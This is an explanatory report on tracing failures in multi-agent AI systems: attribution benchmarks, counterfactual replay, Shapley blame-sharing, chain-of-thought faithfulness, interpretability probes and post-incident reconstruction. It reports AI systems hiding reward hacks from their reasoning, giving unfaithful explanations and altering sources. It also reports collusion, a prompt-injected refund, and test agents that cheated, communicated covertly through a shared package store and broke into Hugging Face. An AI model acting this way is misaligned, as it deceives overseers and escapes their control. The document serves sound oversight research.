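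The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 percent on naming both the category and the location. Some traces were too long for the models to read at once. Google has since released much stronger models, so this 2025 result is a poor guide to how well a model could do on these traces now.

TRAIL marks errors whether or not they caused anything. In one trace, an agent printed a program's whole output although its instructions set a limit of 500 characters. The researchers had added limits like this partly to provoke mistakes. Applied to the sales report, this kind of marking would flag both workers for copying an implausible number and might also flag the group lead. An investigator would still have to find out whose errors affected the result.

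### What graphs add to a flat log

A flat log lists steps in order of time, so a mistake and its consequence may be hundreds of lines apart. Liao and colleagues first have a model reconstruct the connections between steps. It finds the step where the failure becomes visible, then works backwards through the steps that supplied information to it. It then goes through those steps in chronological order, marking where an error enters, passes on unchanged, changes form or is corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. These two searches produce at most four candidates, and the model picks one.

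For the sales report, the backward search would lead from the wrong sentence to the workers' drafts and then to the step that read the table. The forward pass would mark that step as the point where the error entered, because the agents' trace does not include the fault in the forecasting pipeline.

The best evidence that the graph helps is a comparison in Liao's study. With the graph, the model found the right step in 50 percent of short logs and 33 percent of long ones. When the same model chose its candidates directly from the log, with the final check unchanged, those figures were 29 and 19 percent. Accuracy with the graph on short logs fell to 33 percent without the loop search and to 13 percent without the search for spreading errors.

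Other results are less favourable to graphs. CHIEF, a method that has a model build a causal graph of the run, had a reported score of 45.6 percent on short logs and 29.3 percent on long ones. When Luo and colleagues reran it with a different model, it scored 41.3 and 10.3 percent. A2P, which guides the model's reasoning in a single reading of the log, scored 50.0 and 20.7 percent with the same model and used about an eighth as many tokens. If the model draws a wrong link in the graph, every later stage relies on it.

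Luo's own method uses simple rules to link steps, rather than asking a model for the links. The rules connect a step with the step that handed it work, and with earlier steps that contain the same distinctive number, name or quotation. Distinctive means appearing in no more than about a quarter of the records. A figure such as 4.2 million would connect the final sentence with the drafts and the table. The storage page that a group lead started after seeing the forecast doesn't contain the figure, so the rules could connect it only through the handoff.

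The model then reads the connected steps in detail and gets a brief outline of the rest. When it received the full text of every step, its accuracy on LongRCA fell from 23.6 to 19.3 percent and its token use more than doubled.

### What a fuller record is worth

Showing the model less text helps only if that text contains the evidence. If the log keeps worker 17's paragraph but not the table it read, nobody can tell from the log whether the worker misread a correct table or copied a wrong one, and so whether the error began with the worker or earlier.

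TraceElephant, a 2026 benchmark, pairs full execution traces with environments in which an investigator can reproduce the run. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) reports that the benchmark's results show both the traces and the environments improve attribution. Attribution is still difficult, though. In tests by Jin and colleagues on 175 of the benchmark's runs, the best method named the right step in 36 percent of the runs from one agent system and 27 percent from another.

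Giving the model the correct answer also helps, at least in short runs. In the 2025 study, it raised the step-by-step method's accuracy from 15 to 26 percent on short logs but made no real difference on long ones. If the model is given the correct forecast of 420,000, it can find where 4.2 million first appears in a ten-step log, but in a long log many steps may go wrong without containing the final answer.

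### Rerunning with one step changed

None of the methods so far tries out a repair. Liao's final stage is called counterfactual verification, but in it a model reads each candidate and judges whether fixing it would have saved the run. SIRCA has a model propose up to four hypothetical repairs, then removes the repaired steps from a graph to see whether a path to the failure remains. Counterfactual replay carries out the repair:

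1. Restore the agents' contexts, the files and the databases to their state just before the suspected step.
2. Replace the action at that step with a different one.
3. Let the agents carry on by themselves to the end, and record whether the run fails.
4. Repeat this several times, because the agents may act differently each time.
5. Do the same with the original action in place, as a control.
6. Compare the two failure rates.

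Suppose the investigator suspects the coordinator's instruction to the checker, which was to compare the report with the forecast table. In 20 reruns with that instruction, the wrong figure reaches the final report 16 times (80 percent). In the other four, the checker happens to question the figure. The investigator then changes the instruction so that the checker must also look at last year's sales. In 20 reruns with the new instruction, the wrong figure reaches the final report 8 times (40 percent).

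The standard error, which measures how much a rate would typically vary by chance, is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 20) for the lower rate, or about 11 percentage points. For the control it is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 20), or about 9 points. The difference between the rates has a standard error of √(11² + 9²), or about 14 points, and a 95 percent interval from roughly 12 to 68 points. The instruction very probably matters, but it's unclear whether its effect is modest or huge. Halving a standard error takes four times as many reruns, so with five reruns of each version instead of 20, the standard error of the difference would be 28 points and the same result could easily be luck.

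AgenTracer uses replay to produce training data. It replaces actions in failed runs with correct ones to find which step caused the failure, and it also plants faults so that the cause is known from the start. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that AgenTracer's developers then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on 2,500 failures with labelled steps. The trained model only needs to read a log, so its users don't have to rerun the system. Its reported accuracy on Who&When is 37.3 percent on short logs and 20.7 percent on long ones, well above the three methods in the original Who&When study but below the best methods of 2026.

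*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests whether a step caused a failure by returning to it and having the same model decide again from the same context many times. If the resulting runs often succeed, the original decision mattered. This method doesn't require knowing the correct action. In one example, a message to a customer-support agent contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent decides to obey, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Repeating the decision to obey can prevent the failure. Repeating the step that pays out the money changes little, because the decision is already in the context.

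Rerunning from an early step also redoes every later step, so a harmless early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which deciding again still makes a measurable difference, and calls it the point of commitment. The software reports an interval for every effect. Shah tested the method on small artificial systems where the step that caused the failure was known, and it identified that step correctly. This shows that the calculation works, though real runs are much messier.

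Canale and Soulis used replay to test models that diagnose failures. Agents did office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying refunds and processing product recalls. A diagnosing model read a failed run, chose one step and supplied one replacement action. The software restored the shop to its state before that step, checked that the replay reproduced every recorded observation exactly, and let the original agent continue from the replacement action five times. It also ran five controls with the agent's own action at the same step. The score is the success rate of the repaired runs minus that of the controls.

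The control matters because restarting at a random step and repeating the original action led to success 27.7 percent of the time, without any diagnosis. On 62 failures, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points above its controls, with a 95 percent interval from 40 to 63. None of the differences between the models was statistically reliable. All 13 models failed on the same five cases, perhaps because these combined several independent mistakes that one action couldn't undo.

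In one run of 44 steps, the agent failed because its email to a customer was missing something. The 13 models made these choices:

| Replacement | Models choosing it | Successes after repair | Successes in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a better email at step 43 | 9 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Look up an order at step 34 | 3 | 1 or 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Refund a different amount at step 42 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

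The changed refund looked like a repair and made matters worse, which a reader of the log might never have discovered.

In the same study, some models watched runs as they happened and could replace one action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it diagnosed failures afterwards and 30.6 when it had to prevent them. It tended to step in early and make the agent read something, but the agent could still repeat its mistake afterwards. A model that is good at explaining failures may therefore be a poor choice for live supervision.

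The studies by Shah and by Canale and Soulis both used simulated tools. In a real company, a changed step may lead an agent to send a database query that wasn't in the original run, so the recording has no saved result for it. The investigator then needs a working copy of the database as it was on the day of the original run.

Testing every step also takes too many reruns. At 20 reruns each, the 6,000 steps behind the sales report would require 120,000 partial runs, before any controls. If the investigator accepted every difference that passed the usual 5 percent test, about 300 harmless steps could also appear, by chance, to have contributed to the failure. It makes more sense to have a model shortlist four candidates by reading the trace, then test each with 20 reruns and 20 controls, for a total of 160 runs. *Dittany* (2026) describes a similar method, DoVer, which tests hypotheses about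 a failure with targeted changes and reruns.

### When two workers make the same mistake

Workers 17 and 23 both put the wrong figure into their drafts. Suppose the checker approves whatever it receives, and the report fails if the figure appears anywhere in it. If the investigator corrects only one of the two drafts, the report still fails, so someone who tests one step at a time would conclude that neither worker had any effect.

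The usual definition of a decisive error assumes that everything after the corrected step goes right. Here, that oddly assigns the decisive error to whichever worker happened to write first, although the two were working in parallel. *DCFA* (2026) proposes that when no single correction is enough, the decisive error is the one whose correction reduces the failure most, but correcting either worker's error alone doesn't reduce this failure at all.

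The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, shares out a joint result. Imagine a run with all the mistakes corrected, and put them back one at a time, in every possible order. Each mistake's share is the average change it makes when it goes back in. If v is the failure rate with only the listed workers' mistakes present, worker 17's share is:

½ × [v(17) − v(nobody)] + ½ × [v(17 and 23) − v(23)] = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

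Worker 17's mistake causes the failure only when it is added first, because if it is added second, worker 23's mistake has already made the report fail. It comes first in one of the two possible orders, so worker 17's share of the failure is one half. Worker 23's share is also one half by the same calculation, and the two shares add up to the whole failure.

Shah tested the method on the opposite case, in which a run fails only if two steps both go wrong:

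| Mistakes present | Fails if either is wrong | Fails only if both are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Worker 17 only | 1 | 0 |
| Worker 23 only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley share of each | ½ | ½ |

In Shah's simulation, the two steps that caused the failure received 0.44 and 0.45 of the blame, and a third, irrelevant step received about zero. These shares add up to less than 1 because the model can still get a step wrong when it decides that step again.

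The shares are the same in both columns, but fixing either worker saves the report in the right-hand column, while the left-hand column requires fixing both. An investigator therefore needs the underlying failure rates as well as the shares.

The split also depends on which possible causes the investigator includes. Suppose the investigator adds the changed column as a third cause. The report fails when the column is wrong and at least one worker copies the result. The column's error completes the failure in four of the six possible orders, so its share is two thirds. Each worker's share drops from one half to one sixth, although neither worker did anything different.

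Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute as the number of steps grows. The calculation needs a failure rate for every combination of mistakes. Each mistake can be present or absent, so each added step doubles the number of combinations. Forty steps have about 1.1 trillion combinations, and for 6,000 steps the number has more than 1,800 digits. Shah's software instead samples a limited number of random orders and reports how uncertain its estimates are. For forty steps, 100 orders would still require about 4,000 failure rates, or 80,000 reruns at 20 per rate.

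### Whether a failure has one right answer

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that looking for a single cause of a failure is often a mistake. Three experts independently reviewed 289 logs and marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, all three marked 16.2 percent, two marked 27.8 percent, and only one marked 56.1 percent. In one example, an analyst expected the agents to search the web first, while another thought it was fine to start by writing code, so they disagreed about where the run first went wrong.

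According to In and colleagues, models seem bad at attributing failures largely because benchmarks accept only one answer. They ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how often the model identified them as the cause, and compared that ranking with the experts'. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-built system and 0.79 on the shorter, automatically built ones. Random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31.

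The experts disagreed partly because they could mark as many steps as they liked. Two experts who agreed about the original mistake could still differ on whether to mark a later step too. The experts who labeled Who&When had to choose one step and talk until they agreed. The ranking score also gives partial credit, so 0.44 can't be compared with an accuracy of 14 percent. It shows that the models do much better than chance, but not whether they are reliable enough to use.

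The task is still hard when a failure can have several causes. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 failed runs from telecommunications work in which a user had complained, and labelled one or more root causes in each. Their method found at least one true cause in 47 percent of the runs. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed causes and incorrect ones, was about 23 percent.

Agreement between models is also doubtful evidence that they have found the right step. Canale and Soulis checked how often each model chose the step that most other models chose. GPT-6 Astra did so most often, 87 percent of the time, but ranked eighth at producing repairs that worked. The order is uncertain with so few failures, and the two rankings were only loosely related across all 13 models.

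Replay is a reasonable way to resolve this dispute. In the unsent-details case, a better email at step 43 and an order lookup at step 34 both helped, so both diagnoses have some merit, but changing the refund did not help. Several diagnoses can be right at once, and an investigator can still show that others are wrong. One agreed label per failure is a workable convention for a benchmark, but a short list of possible causes with the tested effect of each is more useful to someone repairing a system.

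### A repair that works and the original cause

A successful repair proves that the change was enough to save the run, but not that the changed step was at fault. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making the agent read the policy or correcting the payment would save the run, and their score accepts both repairs. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) instead looks for the step that introduced the error, which would be step 5 in this example.

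In the sales report, telling the checker to look at last year's sales would prevent many failures, so the checker's step is a good place for a repair, even though the checker only did what the coordinator had asked.

A replacement can fix a run even when the step it replaces had nothing to do with the failure. If the investigator replaces worker 12's paragraph on office rents with a message telling everyone that the forecast should be 420,000, the report will probably come out right because the message contains the answer. Canale and Soulis guard against this by deleting or shortening the free text in a replacement action, so that a diagnosing model can't use it to guide the agent.

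To distinguish the step where an error began from a later step where it could have been fixed, the investigator can check whether the information was already wrong when it reached each step. Worker 17 and the forecasting model both received numbers that were already ten times too high, while the warehouses had counted their shipments correctly. The error therefore began when the unit changed and nobody adjusted the job that passed the quantities to the model. Worker 17's own explanation for copying the number would need to be checked separately.

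The rules for choosing a step can select steps at opposite ends of this path. Zhang's definition favours the earliest correction that would have worked. Shah's favours the last moment at which a new decision could still have changed the outcome, which here may well be the checker's approval. A manager who has to send the report tonight can correct the number in the text, but the forecast table will still show 4.2 million to anyone else who reads it until somebody repairs the data job.

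## Checking whether an explanation is true

Suppose the investigator asks worker 17 why it put 4.2 million in its draft. It replies, "I took the figure from the forecast table and compared it with last year's total." Span 04 shows that the worker read the table. But no span shows it opening the sales ledger, so unless last year's total was already in its context, the comparison can't have happened. The false claim reads as fluently as the true one, and a manager who can't see the trace has no reason to doubt either.

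### Why a stated reason is only a report

A language model writes its reasons the way it writes all text, by calculating each token from the text so far. Nothing in that process forces the stated reasons to match the calculation behind an earlier action. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers who looked inside the model found ordinary addition alongside a kind of lookup table for sums such as "something near 36 plus something near 60". When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, but didn't mention the lookup table.

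A model might still have some access to its own workings that an outsider lacks. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each model to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own behavior and, separately, the other model's. Each model predicted its own behavior no better than the other model did. The test found no sign of privileged access, though larger models may differ.

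A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, deserves more attention because the model reads that text as it produces the action. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reviews evidence that often only short stretches of the reasoning influence what the model does. The influence is stronger on problems that take more computation and in models trained to reason. A worker that has to combine twelve regional figures probably depends on what it writes down, while one that copies a single number from a table could write almost anything beforehand and still copy the same number.

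Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful explanation. Reversing a step in the reasoning should change the conclusion, and the conclusion should depend on the stated steps rather than on something else. The explanation should include every critical cause, and its reasoning should be correct. Worker 17's answer fails the first condition, because the draft would contain 4.2 million with or without the comparison. The fourth condition, correct reasoning, is less useful for finding faults, because a true account of a bad decision contains bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues do not treat this condition as strict.

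### Planting a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

To test whether a model's explanation is faithful, researchers usually plant a cause, so they know in advance what a full explanation would mention. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model's answer changes from C to B, the hint very probably caused the change. The score is the share of these changed answers whose written reasoning mentions the hint. If 200 hints change 40 answers, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of the 40, the score is 25 percent. The other 160 questions don't count, because the hint didn't change the answer.

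In 2025, researchers at Anthropic measured how often models that used a hint to answer a question mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Models that had learned during training to exploit hints for a higher reward mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2 percent of the time.

Both models are now old, and newer results vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Scores ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The model's family and training method predicted the score better than its size did. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. A company that stores only its agents' answers would therefore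 lose most of these disclosures.

The scores also depend on the method used to identify mentions. Young used three automated methods to classify the same 10,276 cases, and the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A gap of a few points between models in different studies is therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

These hints were in the question itself, but agents get most of their information through tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested what difference this makes in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked 15 open-weight models questions on which people's values differ, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Text revealing the user's leanings appeared either in the user's message or, with the same wording, in a tool's output. They then checked whether the answer followed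 those leanings and whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

The most useful figure is the share of all answers that follow the user's leanings without any record of that decision:

unrecorded share = share that follow × (1 − share of those with a recorded decision)

If half the answers follow the user's leanings, and the reasoning records the decision in 60 percent of those, the unrecorded share is 20 percent of all answers (0.5 × 0.4). In all 15 models, this share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the material came from a tool. The reasoning was also less likely to record the decision when the model had to infer the leanings from raw emails or browsing history than when it had a summary. Worker 17 read the forecast, its main influence, through a tool, so its reasoning may be especially uninformative about that influence.

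Asking for better explanations worked for only some models. Gema and colleagues instructed the models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source and state how it shaped the answer. The gap between tools and user messages narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven models where it narrowed, it did so mostly because the reasoning became less informative about user messages.

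Gema's team also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect tailored answers. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Access to the reasoning raised its score by at most 0.02 when the material was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the material came from a tool.

A more capable model doesn't necessarily give more faithful explanations. According to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, Anthropic tested whether its models would continue work that compromised research. When Claude Mythos Preview did continue, its output conflicted with its reasoning in 65 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent for Opus 4.6 and 8 percent for Sonnet 4.6, both earlier models.

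Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. Any short text leaves out most of what happens inside a model. When they gave models larger budgets for answering, mentions of the hint rose to as much as 90 percent in some settings. They also found that a hint can change the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions it. This is a good reason not to treat a score of 25 percent as proof that the other 75 percent of explanations are fabricated. But an explanation that omits the decisive cause will still mislead an investigator, even if the rest of it is true.

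### When training grades the explanation

Training can make an explanation less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, gets a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but otherwise doesn't work. Google did not use the run for any production model.

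Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent rarer in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

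If the number of hacks rose by the same 26 percent, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who measured the problem by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought it was shrinking when it was growing. Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning, and the mentions stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although one small run can't establish how large the effect would be in other models.

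A model that is penalized for writing about a shortcut in its reasoning can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it, and training reinforces both. Once a grader scores the reasoning, the reasoning partly reflects what the grader rewards. Google therefore avoids penalizing what its models write in their reasoning.

The same thing could happen to the forty agents without anyone training a model. If the company rated its agents' explanations for how careful they seem and kept the prompts that earned the best ratings, those prompts would produce sentences like "I compared it with last year's total", whether or not the worker compared anything. The company would do better to rate the figures in the report, not the explanations.

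### Whether the cited source supports the claim

Citations are easier to check than reasons, because anyone can open the source. Wu and colleagues introduced SourceCheckup, which automates the check for medical answers, in a 2025 study in *Nature Communications*. It splits an answer into statements, fetches the sources the model cited, and has a language model judge whether they support each statement. The study covered seven models, 800 questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources, and doctors checked a sample of the judgments.

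Between 50 and 90 percent of the answers, depending on the model, were not fully supported by their own sources. For GPT-4o with web search, the sources failed to support about 30 percent of the statements, and nearly half the answers contained at least one unsupported statement. If these failures were spread at random, only 17 percent of answers with five statements would be fully supported. More than half of GPT-4o's answers were, so the failures must cluster in certain answers. A reader who checked one citation in an answer would therefore learn something about the rest of that answer.

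*DeepTRACE* (2025) examined search engines and research agents that write long reports, and found that 40 to 80 percent of their citations were accurate, depending on the system. Models have improved much since both studies, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems. The same method still works for any report with sources.

A citation checker would still approve worker 17's sentence, because it doesn't check the table itself. The checker can catch what Wang and colleagues call an "attributable hallucination", a claim whose content comes from a source that doesn't support it. For example, a worker might read that sales *could* reach 500,000 if a new shop opens, and write that they *will* reach 500,000.

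A correct citation doesn't show that the agent got the claim from the cited page. An agent can write a sentence from memory and then search for a page that agrees with it. The trace may show this if the search came after the draft. Otherwise, the investigator can remove the page and rerun the step to see whether the agent still writes the same sentence.

### What disappears on the way up

In a large system, the person at the top reads a summary of summaries. A system of 10,000 agents would need five levels if each lead handled eight others. If each summary keeps a given fact 95 percent of the time, the fact reaches the top with a probability of 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. A report that depends on 20 such facts would include all of them less than 1 percent of the time. For a fact to reach the top 95 percent of the time, each summary would have to keep it about 99 percent of the time.

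This calculation assumes that each level drops facts at random. If the same model writes every summary with the same preferences, a fact that survives the first summary will probably survive the others, and the total loss may be closer to 5 percent than to 23. But the missing facts would then tend to be of the same kind. A summary of the sales forecast will almost certainly keep the figure of 4.2 million, but it is more likely to drop a worker's note that the quantities had jumped on Monday, which a manager would need in order to question the figure.

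In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Mohamed and colleagues measured distortion over repeated steps by having models repeatedly translate a text between languages. Errors accumulated at a rate that depended on the languages and the complexity of the chain, and careful prompting reduced them. A chain of summaries could lose facts faster, because a summary has to leave things out while a translation is meant to keep everything.

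Some of the changes come from the model's judgment of the source. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines what models do when they must render a source faithfully but its content conflicts with their training. In 65.1 percent of its reasoning texts, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then produced an unfaithful version. GPT-4o most often failed by changing the content without mentioning the change in its reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 was the most faithful of the three.

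Claude's reasoning at least contains an explanation for the change. But group leads normally receive a worker's output without its reasoning, so they would see the summary with no sign that it had been altered. Even someone who read the reasoning might think the change was a responsible one, unless they also knew that the worker's instructions were to report the source as it stood.

A company can limit the damage by including in each summary the span identifiers of the passages behind it, so that a reader can go straight to the worker's original note. It can also measure how often facts are lost by picking 50 at random from the workers' drafts and looking for them in the final report, paying special attention to units, dates and expressions of doubt.

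### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes. Probes like those in OpenAI's monitoring system are trained to detect a pattern in these numbers, such as one that accompanies lying. Running probes on every message takes little compute, but they can find only patterns like those in their training examples.

An attribution graph estimates which of a model's internal features contributed to which others as it produced an answer. In one case Barez and colleagues describe, a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a step-by-step derivation that ended at 4. The graph showed that the model had worked backwards, making up an intermediate value of 0.8 so that the derivation would reach 4. Nobody could have learned this from the text alone. But the graphs take skilled work to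 interpret, and the Anthropic team that built them in 2025 got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

Newer methods describe a model's internal states in words. An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about another model's activations, and a natural-language autoencoder describes them in text. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces VERITAS, which describes how candidate ideas emerge and move through a model's layers as the model writes each token. A classifier then uses these descriptions to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful.

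Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such descriptions help anyone predict what a model will do. An agent received a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated whether the change would affect a certain behavior. It could also consult one of three tools: an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder, or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into labeled features. None of the tools made the agent's predictions more accurate than reading the transcript alone. The result held with predictors from three companies, and after another model searched overnight for better prompts and settings.

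The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but not the connection between them. Among the changes that did affect the behavior, the natural-language autoencoder's output made the causal link explicit in only 0.6 percent of cases. The same kinds of tools had worked well on models that researchers had secretly trained to have a strange habit, because the habit shows up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of an ordinary mistake, such as worker 17's, is usually in what the model has read, along with many other things, so a list of active concepts doesn't identify it.

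Anthropic has used internal readouts to audit Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the readouts for 43 percent of the audit transcripts suggested that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell whether the model behaved better or worse than it would have outside a test.

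Most companies that rent their models from a provider can't use any of these methods themselves, because providers generally return text and not activations.

Researchers have begun to apply probes to groups of agents. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) tested four open-weight models, training probes to distinguish colluding agents from honest ones using the activations at the end of each agent's public messages. As a control, the researchers trained a probe to distinguish two random groups of honest agents, and this probe did little better than guessing.

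*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) tested these probes on agents that were told to collude but refused. The probes mostly detected that an agent had received the instruction, regardless of whether it had decided to collude. A company that relied on them could therefore accuse an agent that had refused. A second test used models that had been trained to have the goal of colluding, so that no prompt mentioned it. The probes still identified those agents, even from messages written before the agents had said anything suspicious in public. Activations therefore carry some information about collusion beyond the instruction itself.

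These probes give each agent a score. They don't trace how one agent's internal state affects another's through a message, which is necessary to explain how a mistake spread through all forty agents.

### When agents exchange no text

Some researchers have built systems in which agents pass each other their internal states instead of text, so an investigator can't read the messages directly. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Zou and colleagues had each agent reason in activations rather than words and pass its stored activations to the next agent. Compared with the baselines they tested, this raised accuracy by up to 14.6 percent and cut output tokens by more than 70 percent. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) describes a way to pass internal states between different models, using a small trained network to convert one model's states into a form the other can use.

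Sending blocks of numbers between agents instead of text is attractive because text is slow to write and discards much of what the model has computed. But the numbers have no agreed meaning for an investigator to go by. A trace can still record that worker 17 sent something to lead 2, and when, but nobody can search the message for "4.2 million" or check whether it contained a warning.

Storage also becomes a problem. In a model with 64 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes per number, a 1,000-token message takes up about 262 megabytes, compared with about four kilobytes as text. At 262 megabytes each, the 2.7 million messages of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run would fill about 700 terabytes.

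Some tracing would still be possible. If the company keeps the numbers and the exact version of each model, an investigator can rerun the receiving agent with the same message or a different one. A tool that describes activations in words could give a rough translation, but it might be incomplete. Paying for the extra tokens is probably worthwhile for work that someone may later have to explain.

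### Judging a particular explanation

The easiest check is to compare an explanation with the recorded links, as the investigator did with worker 17's answer. The comparison catches agents that report work they never did, and software can do much of it. It can't confirm why an agent acted, because an agent may open the ledger and then ignore it.

The investigator can next change the stated cause and rerun the step. If worker 17 compares forecasts with last year's total of about 400,000, it should object more often as the number in the table gets further from that total. The investigator can put 42 million in the table, then 420 million, and run the step 20 times with each. If the worker copies the number every time, the comparison had no effect on its decision, whatever explanation it wrote.

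Karvonen and colleagues built an automated version of this procedure, in which an investigating agent runs 5 to 15 such experiments for each puzzling behavior. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B incorrectly gave the range of values returned by `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The agent suspected that the parameter names, `max` and `min`, had caused the error. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with the original names and in 1 of 30 with the names changed to `a` and `b`.

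To build their test questions, Karvonen's team counted a change to the prompt as having an effect if it moved the rate of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moved the rate by 15 points or less. They left out changes that fell in between. A company could use the same cutoffs and label the middle range "unclear". An investigation costs about one to two dollars, so explaining all 6,000 steps of the sales report this way would cost about $6,000 to $12,000. It makes more sense to test only the explanations somebody will act on.

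A negative result needs care because one cause can hide the effect of removing another, as with the matching mistakes of workers 17 and 23. Worker 17 might say it trusted the table because its instructions called the table "official". If the table's title also contains that word, the investigator has to remove it from both the instructions and the title.

If the company routinely uses a model to explain the agents' behavior, it should also test this explainer on cases with known answers. Engineers can take 50 old runs and plant a different fault in each, such as a changed unit, a missing document or a misleading note in a tool's output. They should also include some unaltered runs to measure how often the explainer reports a fault that isn't there. If the explainer finds 45 of the 50 planted faults, its true success rate on faults of this kind is probably between 79 and 96 percent.

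Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, just as the interpretability tools did better on habits implanted in models than on ordinary behavior. The test set should therefore include real failures whose causes someone has confirmed by counterfactual replay. The engineers should also keep separate scores for faults that arrived through tools and faults in the instructions, and repeat the test whenever the company changes the explainer's model or prompt.

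## Reconstructing an episode after the fact

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators had to explain the break-in from whatever records were left. They had not chosen what the software logged, and there were no planted faults for them to look for.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises, with tens of thousands of agents, and wanted each agent to work alone. The makers of the exercises estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs have no solution of the required kind. Agents stuck with these looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave notes for one another in a shared store of software packages, which they then used as a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra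 and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and used about $400,000 of free model credits from OpenAI. They examined a copy of the message board and a set of agents' transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

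### From 1.2 million entries to 70,000 messages

The part of the package store that served as the board held about 20 million files and directories. Agents began the names of their messages with "zz", probably because the usual listing ran in reverse alphabetical order, which put them first. A search for the prefix returned 1,200,597 entries. The investigators and an OpenAI researcher also looked into the other 18.8 million and found nothing that seemed like deliberate communication.

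Most of the remaining entries were pieces of files rather than messages, because an agent had to cut a file up and post each piece separately to share it. The investigators' software looked for entries with the same beginning and a running number, put them in order and tried to decode the result. This recovered 4,489 complete files, and another 1,366 groups were clearly files with parts missing or damaged. Other search patterns sorted the messages by their opening words, such as "ASK" or "RESULT".

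| Type of entry | Number of entries |
|---|---|
| Pieces of 5,855 files | 1,048,169 |
| Information and ideas | 37,597 |
| Questions and requests | 19,327 |
| Results | 6,753 |
| Coordination, such as "hold" or "stop" | 3,854 |
| Automatic logs | 3,146 |
| Unclassified, probably mostly pieces of files | 81,751 |

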